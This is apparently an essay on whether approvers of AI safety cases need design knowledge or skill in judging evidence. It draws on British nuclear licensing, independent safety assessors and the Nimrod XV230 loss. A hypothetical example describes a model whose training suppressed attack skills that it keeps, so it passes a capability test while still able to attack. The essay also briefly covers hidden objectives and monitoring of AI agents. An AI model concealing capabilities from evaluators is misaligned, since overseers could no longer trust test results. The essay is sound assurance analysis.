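# Should the people who sign AI safety cases be qualified by skill in judging evidence or by knowledge of the design?

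## What must the person who signs a safety case know?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft write safety cases for hazardous work, and some AI developers now write them for new models. Someone has to approve the case before the work can go ahead, and that person has usually needed some knowledge of how engineers designed the system. Such knowledge may be becoming scarce for AI models, because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. One response would be to choose approvers instead for their skill in judging how strongly tests, studies of a model's internals and arguments support a claim of safety.

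In a simple example, a company stores spent nuclear fuel in a pond cooled by two pumps and wants to replace one of them. Its engineers claim that the water will stay well below boiling even if a pump fails. They argue that either pump alone can carry away the fuel's heat, and as evidence they offer a heat calculation, the manufacturer's flow tests and the maintenance records of similar pumps. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator, looks for this trail from claim through argument to evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases*, ONR's June 2026 guide for its inspectors, leaves the layout and notation to the company.

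The fitters may start only after a senior manager, the signatory, has read and approved the case. The company is the duty-holder, because the law makes whoever holds the site licence responsible for safety. It may call one of its managers the "safety case owner", but ONR points out that the legal duty to produce an adequate case stays with the company.

*LC 14*, ONR's inspection guide on safety documents, refers to approval by staff "of an appropriate level within the licensee's management" before the activity starts, though ONR does not call them signatories. Their approval comes late in a chain of checks. The company sorts its safety documents by the harm that badly conceived or badly executed work could cause. For the more hazardous categories, it may need an independent assessment by people outside both operations and the team that wrote the case, and its Nuclear Safety Committee should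 then consider the case too. The signatory therefore has a good deal of other people's judgement to draw on when deciding.

### Suitably qualified and experienced

Licence Condition 12, a standard condition of British nuclear site licences, requires the company that holds the licence to ensure that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" (SQEPs) perform duties that may affect the safety of operations. The condition does not list degrees, subjects or years of service. Instead, inspectors check that each company has worked out what the phrase requires for each of its posts. *Licence Condition 12*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's inspection guide of January 2026, offers a sample definition of a SQEP as someone whose training and experience demonstrate that they are competent to perform the safety duties of their own role.

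ONR's *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022) adopts the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of competence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge to do a job effectively and efficiently "to an established standard". ONR treats being competent and being SQEP as broadly the same.

Under this definition, the skills and knowledge a person needs depend on the job. A pump fitter needs different ones from the director who decides how many fitters the site employs. ONR wants both to be SQEP, along with managers, designers and the people who write safety cases, because bad work in an office can create a weakness in the plant that nobody notices for years. The licensee lists every role that could affect safety, up to and including the board, breaks each role into tasks, and uses the tasks to work out what the person in that role must be able to do. This includes technical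 knowledge and less tangible abilities, among them decision making and challenge, which ONR names specifically. Roles with authority over significant safety decisions may require more qualifications and experience than others.

So neither the condition nor the definition requires every signatory to have design knowledge. A licensee may still conclude from its own analysis of the job that the signatory needs it, and most would presumably want at least some for the cooling pump.

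When ONR wants a particular individual to know the plant, it says so. A "duly authorised person" directly controls and supervises operations that may affect safety, and ONR's sample definition of that post includes demonstrated knowledge of the plant and its safety case. Its sample definition of a SQEP does not mention such knowledge. This is weak support for dropping the requirement for design knowledge, because both definitions are only examples, which a licensee may word differently, and a person who approves a safety case can do at least as much damage as a person who supervises a shift.

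ONR allows a licensee to waive part of the training for a candidate, provided that it assesses the candidate to the same or an equivalent standard. The British rules could therefore conceivably permit a signatory who has never designed anything. The words "established standard" make this difficult to apply to AI. Nuclear licensees have decades of practice in assessing plant supervisors, whereas a standard for judges of AI evidence, and the tests to go with it, would still need to be written.

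### What the organisation must know

ONR is far less flexible about the company as a whole. Its *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) requires a licensee to show that it knows enough about its plant's design and the safety case to cover everything on its site. The Design Authority, the part of the company that holds this knowledge, is independent of operations, reports to the board and can reject proposed design changes.

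ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) sets out the minimum that a Design Authority should know. Applied to the fuel pond, the list runs roughly as follows:

- why the pond has two pumps of this size, and what research lies behind that choice;
- the requirements, codes and loads that the designers worked from, and the operating and safety limits that came out;
- the heat calculation in detail, with the ability to reproduce it if necessary;
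- the inspections, analyses and tests by which the designers checked their work;
- every assumption made along the way, and what years of operation have since taught about the design.

No one person has to know all of this. ONR describes the Design Authority as the collective capability of the people in its posts. The licensee may also leave detailed knowledge of some systems to outside firms, often the original designers. ONR calls these firms Responsible Designers. The licensee remains responsible for the design as a whole, and it must keep enough knowledge in-house to understand what the firms tell it. ONR calls a company that can do this an "intelligent customer", meaning that it can specify work, supervise it, and judge the result before accepting it.

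Nuclear practice partly separates design knowledge from ownership of the safety case. ONR writes that at a running plant, the operations function should ordinarily own the case, rather than the Design Authority. The separation goes further for submarine reactors and nuclear warheads, where the Design Authority is outside the licensee and the licensee has to "co-operate intelligently" with it. In each arrangement, the people who rely on the case can reach someone who holds the design knowledge.

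The loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, with 14 people on board, is the standard British warning about poor safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reprints Charles Haddon-Cave's criticisms of the aircraft's safety case, and of others like it, from his 2009 review. He objected to companies routinely buying in their cases from consultants who had little practical knowledge of the aircraft and might never have seen one. He also endorsed a list of traps by Tim Kelly of the University of York, which includes an "imbalance of skills". A good case needs someone to build it and someone to challenge its assumptions, but too often nobody is able to challenge them. Haddon-Cave's review therefore offers support both to people who think signatories need to know the machine and to people who think they need to be better critics.

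### Two kinds of knowledge about an AI model

The Design Authority's list translates fairly well to AI, although nuclear law does not bind AI developers. Design knowledge of an AI model covers its training data, the objectives that training rewarded, the training code, and the changes to all of these, with the reasons for each change.

Knowledge of the design covers nearly everything there is to know about a pump. An engineer with the drawings, the materials and the physics can work out what each part does and what will happen when a bearing seizes. But the behaviour of a large neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, depends on billions of numbers called weights, which no engineer chooses. A training program adjusts them in small steps to improve the model's score on the training objective. The developer can know the training program thoroughly and print out every weight,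 but still lack mechanism knowledge, which is knowledge of the computation the weights perform when the model answers a question.

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Its developer may know exactly which example conversations trained it to refuse, but not know whether the model detects dangerous chemistry or only certain words. The difference matters to a signatory because a model that detects only certain words may well answer a reworded request.

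Builders of large neural networks have never fully known how the networks work, even when people wrote every line of the training code. ONR asks a Design Authority to be able to reproduce a design calculation, but that ability is less useful for AI. A developer who repeated the whole training run would have a second set of weights that nobody can fully explain. Design knowledge has therefore always had less to contribute to AI safety than to nuclear safety.

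Developers now also risk losing design knowledge as AI does more of the development work. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published measurements of its own research and development. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the main result was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude leads or collaborates in more than 90% of the work, and it does not operate without human involvement in any measured area.

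Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor key metrics. For now, outsiders have little to go on besides the company's own figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

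The 26% also doesn't measure how much knowledge people have lost. An engineer who sets Claude a task, supervises it and accepts the result may understand that result in detail or may have skimmed a summary, and the figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Anthropic warns that the growing role of AI could make future systems harder for people to understand. Its earlier survey of staff suggests how that might happen. Engineers and researchers used Claude most often to fix code errors and to learn about the codebase, so some of what they know about the design already comes through the model.

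Design knowledge can become so scarce that only one or two people, or only the AI system, could explain why a filter removed certain documents from the training data. It can also become incomplete. If an AI agent tries forty settings and keeps the one with the best score, there may be no reason for the choice beyond the score. Human engineers have always done some of this, but more slowly, and they could remember a fair amount of it.

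Good records would help with scarcity only up to a point, because there are so many of them. Raj reported that Anthropic's monitoring software reviewed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026, and that the company passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to human staff. The software checks for dangerous behaviour and can't replace a design review, but a future Design Authority would have to recover the reasons for a design from records on this scale.

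ONR has faced a small version of this problem in nuclear safety. Its 2026 guide asks companies to disclose where and how they used AI in a safety case, whether to draft text, compile arguments or run safety analyses, and to oversee the AI's output appropriately. ONR presents this as the only new expectation in a guide that otherwise makes no fundamental change to its standards, and it has not relaxed its test of companies' competence in return.

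### Three versions of the proposal

An AI developer that is short of people with design knowledge could change what qualifies a signatory. The change might be drastic or modest, and much of the disagreement about it depends on which version people mean. The three versions are labelled here as full replacement, divided competence and restricted replacement, but these names have no standing in any regulation. ONR's inspection guide for Licence Condition 12 contains no such proposal.

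Under full replacement, the signatory must be able to judge evidence but need not know what went into the model, and the developer need not employ anyone who does. A rule for AI that copied only the SQEP definition could allow this, once there was an established standard for the job. It could not if it also copied the demands on the organisation, because a nuclear licensee with nobody able to explain why its plant is as it is would effectively have no Design Authority. Defenders of full replacement therefore need a reason to treat AI differently. The most promising one is probably that design knowledge helps so little in predicting what a neural network will do that losing it matters less than the nuclear comparison suggests. Their opponents can reply that a developer which already lacks mechanism knowledge has the greatest need to keep its design knowledge.

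Divided competence is much closer to what nuclear companies do now. The signatory judges the evidence, other members of the team contribute knowledge of the design, and neither can approve a model alone. The signatory would still need to understand training methods well enough to ask the right colleague the right question and notice a poor answer, much as an intelligent customer must understand the work of a Responsible Designer. It is hard to say in general how much understanding is enough. Divided competence also assumes that some colleagues know the design. If AI systems have done most of the building, the design expert on the team may know little more than the signatory, and the arrangement would then amount to full replacement.

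Under restricted replacement, a signatory could do without design knowledge only where the safety argument does not depend on how the developer built the model. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot send data to the outside world because it runs on a computer with no network connection. That argument depends on the computer and the room around it, and hardly at all on the model's training history. If the developer instead argues that a model has no hidden objective because nothing in its training would have rewarded one, the argument depends almost entirely on the training history, and a signatory who does not know that history cannot check it.

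Most real arguments fall between these examples. A good score on a safety test can mislead a reader who doesn't know that the test questions were in the training data, even though the score looks like evidence anyone can judge. Before the restriction can be applied, somebody has to decide which arguments depend on how the model was built, and that decision may itself require design knowledge.

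## How much design knowledge do independent safety assessors need?

British defence and railway projects have long used independent safety assessors (ISAs) to judge the safety of systems designed by others. An ISA judges, separately from everyone who designs, develops or operates a system, whether its safety requirements are adequate for the planned use and whether it meets them. This definition comes from the ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), a guidance note by a joint committee of four British professional bodies in engineering and computing. The role is probably the closest working precedent for an AI signatory who judges evidence without having built the model. ISAs can start a job without knowing the design as well as the designers do, but they know the technology and can question the designers.

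### Origins in nuclear power and defence

*Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (Froome, 2005) traces the assessor's role to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. At the time, Froome and Robin Bloomfield worked in the Health and Safety Department of the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company behind the project. The department scrutinised safety independently of operations, up to board level, and dealt with the nuclear regulator. The two men drew on this experience for the independent assessor in Interim Defence Standard 00-56, of which they were the principal drafters and which the Ministry of Defence published in 1991. Defence had no statutory safety regulator, so they intended the assessor to provide an outside opinion and also to take on some of a regulator's duties.

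Late in the drafting, the committee overseeing the standard changed the title from "assessor" to "auditor". Froome thinks this has confused people about the job ever since. An ordinary auditor checks that a company did what it planned, and needs only the plans and the records. Froome wants a safety auditor to do more, because safety is a property of the equipment rather than of the process that produced it. A contractor can follow every procedure and still deliver a truck with bad brakes. Froome gives the example of a contractor who won't hand over the data behind a claimed failure rate, arguing that analysing data isn't part of an audit. Froome thinks the contractor must provide the data if the assessor judges it essential to the safety argument.

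### What an assessor does with a safety argument

Froome sets out the argument at the top of a typical safety case. The system is safe to use because:

- the project has defined "safe" and captured the definition correctly in the safety requirements;
- the system meets those requirements;
- the contractor and the users will keep it safe over its lifetime through the way they work and manage safety;
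- the assumptions on which the case depends are valid.

The assessor breaks each claim down and decides whether its support is complete and correct. Many safety cases leave the argument implicit, so the assessor has to reconstruct it first.

Suppose the system is a new braking computer for an army truck. To check the safety requirements, the assessor reads the contract for gaps and contradictions, attends some of the meetings where engineers analyse hazards, and compares the project's criteria for acceptable risk with official guidelines and similar projects. The assessor also checks that the description of the computer and its surroundings is detailed enough for a reader to follow the argument. Someone with general knowledge of vehicles and safety law could do most of this without knowing why the engineers chose a particular processor.

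Reading is often not enough to establish that the computer meets its requirements. Froome describes assessors running their own analyses, such as a model of how often the hardware or software will fail, to check the contractor's argument. An assessor can't build such a model without knowing what the parts are and how they depend on each other, for example whether two brake circuits share a power supply. The ISA Working Group adds that an assessor may witness the tests of a high-risk function and review each test's purpose, specification and environment. A conscientious assessor will therefore learn a good deal about the design during the assessment.

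ISAs may point out faults but may not fix them. Froome writes that an assessor should decline a contractor's request to rewrite a weak section, because the assessor would then own part of the argument. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) permits general advice, such as how to interpret a standard, but warns assessors against telling a project which design option to take. These limits somewhat reduce the need for design knowledge, since it is easier to notice that an analysis has left out the power supply than to design a better power supply.

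Requiring independence can also make knowledgeable assessors harder to find. Froome accepts that a contractor may reasonably turn down an assessor from a rival company, who could let slip what they had learned, and that it may then be harder to find someone with experience of the domain. AI developers would soon run into this problem, because many of the people who have trained the largest models work for one of a few competing companies.

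### What an assessor has to know

The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) sorts the requirements into three kinds. Technical competence is skill in the methods of safety work, such as assessing risk, reviewing documents, auditing processes and reporting the findings. Behavioural competence includes making judgements, resisting inappropriate influence and recognising threats to one's independence. Knowledge covers the field's engineering, laws and standards, and related disciplines such as software and human factors.

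The framework requires assessors to have safety or engineering knowledge of the "domain, system, application area or technology". In its 2011 note the Working Group also wrote that an ISA will generally have acquired expertise in at least one technology before building up competence in safety assessment, so most ISAs are presumably engineers who moved into judging other engineers' work. However, an assessor need not be able to carry out every task that he or she assesses. The Working Group's example is a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through a design asking what would happen if, say, a flow were too high, too low or absent. An assessor benefits from understanding how such a study works but may never have performed one.

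The "or" in that list permits an assessor who understands railway signalling but doesn't know the design of the particular system under assessment. The equivalent assessor for AI would know how developers generally train models, how test questions leak into training data and how a badly chosen reward can teach a model to cheat, but not how the particular model under assessment was trained. Someone good at weighing evidence in general but with no background in machine learning would be unlikely to qualify as an ISA for AI.

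The framework also describes levels of competence, in which an expert understands why people in the field do things as they do, knows how systems have failed in the past, and can work in novel situations. The Working Group recommends a more rigorous check of competence where the design is "novel or untried". Such competence is hard to show in AI, where developers change their methods often and the record of past failures is short.

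One person is unlikely to have all the competence needed to assess a complex system. Under the Working Group's code, the team should have this competence collectively, with one assessor taking overall responsibility, and should bring in specialists for whatever it lacks. Froome also prefers teams, partly because the members can review each other's work. A team could therefore be led by someone whose main strength is judging evidence, as long as another member understood the software.

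European railway law provides a more detailed version of this arrangement. Under EU Regulation 402/2013, an independent assessment body examines how a company has managed the risks of a change to the railway. In its *Recommendation for Use NR 03*, the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) says the body does not need the same technical knowledge as the company proposing the change. ERA considers "a different mind-set" and competence in risk assessment more important. But the body must also show technical competence in each area for which it seeks accreditation, such as rolling stock, signalling or energy. The requirements apply to the body as a whole, so no individual assessor has to meet all of them.

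ERA wants at least one member of the assessment team to have a good overall understanding of the system and its connections with the rest of the railway. It regards this as more important than being the best expert in a single field, partly because assessors can't check everything. They select samples of the company's risk assessment to examine in depth, and choosing the right samples takes technical knowledge as well as skill in risk assessment. An assessor who knew nothing about trains might examine ten well-written analyses of door sensors and miss the one about the brakes.

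The body must also have access to experts with in-depth technical knowledge. ERA lets the team's safety experts judge when they need this help. This is a weakness because they have to know enough to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge.

### Advising and signing

An ISA's job differs from a signatory's in ways that weaken the precedent. In the defence practice that Froome describes, the assessor gives an opinion but has no veto. The project team leader is the duty-holder, who accepts full responsibility for safety and may overrule the assessor's recommendations. If the project rejects the assessor's judgement, the Working Group expects the assessor to tell others responsible for the system about the safety implications, including the safety authority if appropriate.

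The duty-holder can correct an assessor's mistake, but a signatory's mistake may put a dangerous system into service. This suggests that signatories need more design knowledge than assessors. One could also reasonably argue that they need less, because they can rely on the assessor's report and everyone else's work.

Much depends on how the signatory handles disagreement between the advisers. If the engineers think a valve is adequate and the assessor thinks it isn't, a signatory who knows nothing about valves may have little basis for choosing between them except their seniority and how confident they sound. The signatory could refuse to approve anything until they agree, but that would in effect give the assessor the veto that the defence rules withhold.

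Signatories may also be under more pressure than ISAs. Froome wants a searching assessment to improve an ISA's career prospects, but a senior manager who refuses to sign is usually holding up their own company's project.

ISAs also work beside a design team that can answer questions, such as why a relay is in the circuit. Froome expects the contractor to give ISAs the information they need for an independent opinion. The Working Group's framework includes interviewing staff and then checking their answers against observations, measurements and records.

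The signatory of an AI safety case could do the same as long as someone at the company knew the answer. If an AI system had chosen the training data and written most of the code, the signatory might have to question that system or search its logs, and would need an independent way to check the answers. The ISA precedent therefore supports divided competence, in which the judge of evidence and the people who know the design depend on each other, but it offers little support for full replacement, in which nobody at the company needs to know the design.

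### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 in 2006 is a good test of how much an independent reader can catch, because an independent adviser worked on its safety case and Haddon-Cave's review examined what the adviser did. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that eleven minutes after the aircraft refuelled in mid-air, warnings indicated fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. The crew made their last radio contact five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot reported that the aircraft had exploded.

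Fuel had almost certainly met a hot pipe called the cross-feed duct. According to a Society of Petroleum Engineers summary of the case, the duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. It ran through the bottom of a bay in the aircraft, close to fuel pipes.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave attributed the danger aboard Nimrod XV230 to design flaws from three periods. Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected a cooling system to it in about 1979 and made a permanent modification for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling (executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

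The aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, should have caught these flaws. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance puts the cost at £400,000.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two percentages can't be added together because Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was both. These labels matter because a hazard log records a project's safety decisions, and those decisions are unfinished for an open hazard. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* describes the log as a way of tracking what people decided about each hazard, when and why.

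In his summary, Haddon-Cave severely criticises everyone who handled the case. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully, and it had failed to appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case properly. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

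The companies said little in their first responses, which appear in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE Systems said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report and promised to learn from it.

### What careful reading would have caught

A careful reader who knew nothing about aircraft could probably have stopped the sign-off. BAE Systems kept quiet at the meetings about how much work was unfinished, but anyone who read its reports and counted the hazards would presumably have found out. Two fifths of the hazards were still open, many with only a vague recommendation of further work. A reader doesn't need to know what a cross-feed duct is to see that this leaves no support for a claim that the hazards are under control. QinetiQ failed here because it didn't read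 the reports diligently, and more design knowledge would not have fixed that.

However, refusing to sign would not have made the aircraft safe, because somebody still had to decide how dangerous H73 was. The project team eventually classed the hazard as "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate. A reader without design knowledge might have seen that the reasoning was weak, but showing that the classification was wrong required knowing that the duct could reach about 400 degrees and that fuel could leak onto it. Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest it was a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe. That danger is obvious from a description of the compartment but much harder to see from a label and a risk category.

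Omissions are harder to find than unfinished entries. According to Haddon-Cave, the safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay. Nothing on the page would have alerted a reader who knew only how to check arguments. An assessor who knew aircraft in general might well have asked what would put out a fire there, even without seeing a drawing of a Nimrod. This is a good reason for the ISA profession to insist on knowledge of the technology. An AI safety case would have a similar gap if it left out that the test questions had been in the training data. An assessor who knew the technology would think to ask about this, but would still need to get the answer from a colleague or a reliable record.

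The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone trained to weigh evidence would be suspicious of this, since a long run of safe flights can happen even if each one carries a small risk of catastrophe. The permanent refuelling modification also dated only from about 1989, so most of the earlier flights were poor evidence about the risk of an overflow during refuelling. A reader who didn't know this would have given the 30 years too much weight.

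Design knowledge did not guarantee a sound safety case either. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, should have had the best access to the design, yet it produced the defective reports. This is strong evidence that knowing the design is not enough to qualify someone to sign, but weaker evidence that such knowledge is unnecessary, because a company can hold the drawings from 1969 without employing anyone who remembers the design's flaws. The drawings may also be out of date. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old aircraft described them "as designed" and ignored their deterioration. The personnel and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

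Haddon-Cave wanted people who knew the aircraft to be more involved in safety cases. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. In a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, he noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority's current guidance, *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, makes "the operator, who understands the system" responsible for identifying and managing risk. The ISA Working Group also checked its code of practice against the review before reissuing it in 2012, and that edition calls for assessors to be competent in the relevant technology and domain.

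## What can a reviewer judge from the structure of a safety argument?

Anyone who read the Nimrod reports could have counted the open hazards. Most weaknesses in a safety case are harder to see, but a reviewer can find many of them without knowing the system's design, by checking how the parts of the argument fit together. Others look like sound reasoning, and a reviewer will miss them without some knowledge of the system.

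### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases follow a form called claims-arguments-evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something people observed, such as a test report. An argument is an explanation of why a piece of evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports the claim above it. A diagram of the case looks like an upside-down tree, with one top claim at the root and evidence at the tips of the branches.

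Suppose an AI developer wants to release a model as an office assistant that can browse the web and run programs. One branch of its safety case runs as follows:

- **Top claim:** the assistant cannot carry out an attack on a company's computer network.
- **Claim 1:** the model failed all 50 tasks in a test of network attack skills.
- **Claim 2:** the 50 tasks cover every skill that such an attack requires.
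- **Argument:** the model failed at everything an attack requires, so it cannot carry one out.
- **Evidence:** the test report supports claim 1, and a comparison of the tasks with past attacks, by two security specialists, supports claim 2.

A reviewer can start with the terms. The developer uses "cannot" to mean that the assistant would succeed in fewer than one attempt in ten, which is a weaker claim than the word suggests. The test fits that definition well, because an assistant that succeeded one time in ten would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of failing 50 independent attempts in a row.

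The term "the assistant" is a bigger problem. The top claim is about an assistant that browses the web and runs programs, whereas claim 1 is about "the model", and the testers recorded that the model answered every task in writing, with no tools. The tests therefore didn't cover the tool use in the top claim. The reviewer has found a serious flaw by comparing the wording of two claims and a test report, without knowing anything about the model's training. Some general knowledge of computing does help in judging how serious the flaw is, such as knowing that someone who can't describe how to scan a network for weak points may still be able to run a program that does it.

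The developer accepts the criticism and repeats the test with the tools switched on, and the model again fails all 50 tasks. The reviewer now checks whether the top claim follows from the claims below it, and it still doesn't. The argument depends on the unstated assumption that the model failed because it lacked the skills. The reviewer writes this down as claim 3. The top claim follows once claim 3 is added, but nobody has offered evidence for claim 3.

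Finally, the reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would weaken or overturn a step if they were true. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a log of the assistant breaking into a practice network last month. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't justify the claim, such as a test time limit that no one could meet. For claim 3, an obvious possible defeater is that the model has the skills but didn't use them.

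That is what happened in this example. An earlier version of the model did well on similar tasks, so the developer rewarded the model during training for giving up on anything that resembled a network attack. The training suppressed the tested skill without removing it, and a request worded as routine maintenance might bring it out. None of this appears in the safety case. A reviewer who works only from the structure can notice that claim 3 has no support and refuse to accept the case until it has some. To find out that claim 3 is false, the reviewer needs the training records, a colleague who knows them, or new tests designed to bring out a hidden skill.

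The developer could also fill the gap with a false claim. An engineer might write that no training targeted these tasks, unaware that an AI agent had added training examples for them. The argument would then look complete, and a reviewer who checked only its structure would have no further reason to object.

Real reviews follow much the same order. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes four review stages, drawn from Tim Kelly's work, in the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, another common way of drawing safety arguments. The reviewer traces which evidence supports which claim, looks for structural errors such as circular arguments, checks that the wording is complete and unambiguous, and finally asks whether the argument is convincing. The last stage takes the most effort and the most knowledge of the field. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's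 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), external reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case worked through its argument in a similar way and found faults including undefined terms and unresolved defeaters.

### Logic and knowledge of the world

In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), John Rushby, a computer scientist at the American research institute SRI International, sorts doubts about a safety case into two kinds. "Logic doubt" is about whether the conclusions follow from the premises. "Epistemic doubt" is about whether people's knowledge of the system, its surroundings and its hazards is accurate and complete. This distinction helps separate the two flaws in the office assistant's case.

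Rushby thinks software could remove most logic doubt. Engineers would write the claims in a formal language, and a program would check whether the conclusions follow from the premises. A reviewer could delete an assumption and see which conclusions no longer followed. Where a step depends on someone's expertise, the program would accept it under a rule equivalent to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. It would not check whether the expert was right. Rushby illustrates this limit with a computer-verified proof of the existence of God, in which the logic is correct but most readers will still want to examine the premises closely.

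He regards epistemic doubt as the main challenge in safety cases. He suspects it will be much harder to show that engineers' knowledge is complete, for example that they have identified every hazard, than to show that what they have written down is valid. He attributes all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft to faulty system requirements, or to mismatches between these and the software requirements. A careful reader might catch a mismatch by comparing the two sets of requirements, but faulty system requirements are harder to catch this way because the software may follow them perfectly.

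Rushby's distinction weakens the case for qualifying signatories by their skill with arguments, because the part of the review that needs least knowledge of the system is also the part that a computer can most easily take over. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) already describes a way to analyse such cases with a reasoning program. If software takes over the logic, human signatories will mostly judge the premises, and that depends more on knowledge of the system.

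### How Assurance 2.0 uses the distinction

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who helped to draft the 1991 defence standard, built this distinction into a method called Assurance 2.0. It has two basic kinds of step: evidential steps, in which evidence supports a claim directly, and reasoning steps, in which several smaller claims support a larger one. Rushby (2017) explains in a set of slides that a reviewer weighs items of evidence together, whereas the claims in a reasoning step combine logically and must all hold.

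Bloomfield and Rushby want reasoning steps to be deductive wherever possible, which means the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. An argument that deals with hazards one by one is deductive only if the list of hazards is complete, so the case needs a "side claim", backed by evidence, that the list is complete. Claim 3 in the office assistant's case is also a side claim. If the developer has no evidence for a side claim yet, the case can carry a placeholder marked "something missing here".

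Evidential steps need a different kind of check. Evidence should be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, a comparison that statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a system has passed each test. Its developers checked the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of the system. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the requirements have changed since, because the old check doesn't cover changed requirements. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby give the check no value.

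The AI equivalent would be a safety test that the developer ran before a final round of training. A good reviewer would ask what that round changed but, like an ISA, would depend on a colleague or a reliable record for the answer.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a safety case ready when the people responsible have searched thoroughly for defeaters and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some smaller doubts will always remain, but somebody must have examined each one and made a conscious decision about it. This standard is demanding, but a reviewer can apply it only to doubts that people have thought of.

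If every reasoning step is deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, a reviewer can calculate confidence in the top claim by multiplying together the confidence in each bottom claim. Ten bottom claims at 95% confidence each would give about 60% for the top claim. However, the individual figures are often guesses. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer to judge evidence with rough grades such as low, medium and high. They cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, all of which could produce implausible results.

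A reviewer can also count defeaters, which are doubts about the argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of defeaters resolved alongside the number identified, so a case with eight resolved out of ten scores 8|10. The score doesn't show how much each resolved doubt should raise anyone's confidence, and a reviewer who thought of only two easy doubts and resolved both could report a perfect 2|2.

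*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives deduction a smaller role. It argues that no single mode of reasoning is enough for AI, and that safety cases also need statistical reasoning, explanations of unexpected behaviour and analogies with earlier systems. Bloomfield and Rushby do allow non-deductive steps where these are unavoidable. The disagreement makes little difference in the office assistant's case, because the argument is deductive only by putting all the uncertainty into claim 3, where it is easier to see but just as hard to resolve.

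Few engineers seem to rely on Assurance 2.0 so far. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks, but notes that at most two of 19 practitioners in a recent study named it as a way of gaining confidence. A tidy case also doesn't prove that the person who signs it understands it. *Understanding* (2026), which compares Assurance 2.0 with the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding, says that mechanisms for demonstrating "grasp" need further development.

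### How well people find flaws

There is little evidence on how reliably people can do this kind of review. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports an exercise in which two of the researchers independently read three real safety cases and marked any faulty reasoning. The team chose cases whose organisation made them readable without expert knowledge of the field, so the exercise resembles the job of a signatory without design knowledge. Both readers had at least a basic understanding of fallacies from philosophy. Afterwards they compared notes and agreed which of their comments identified real fallacies.

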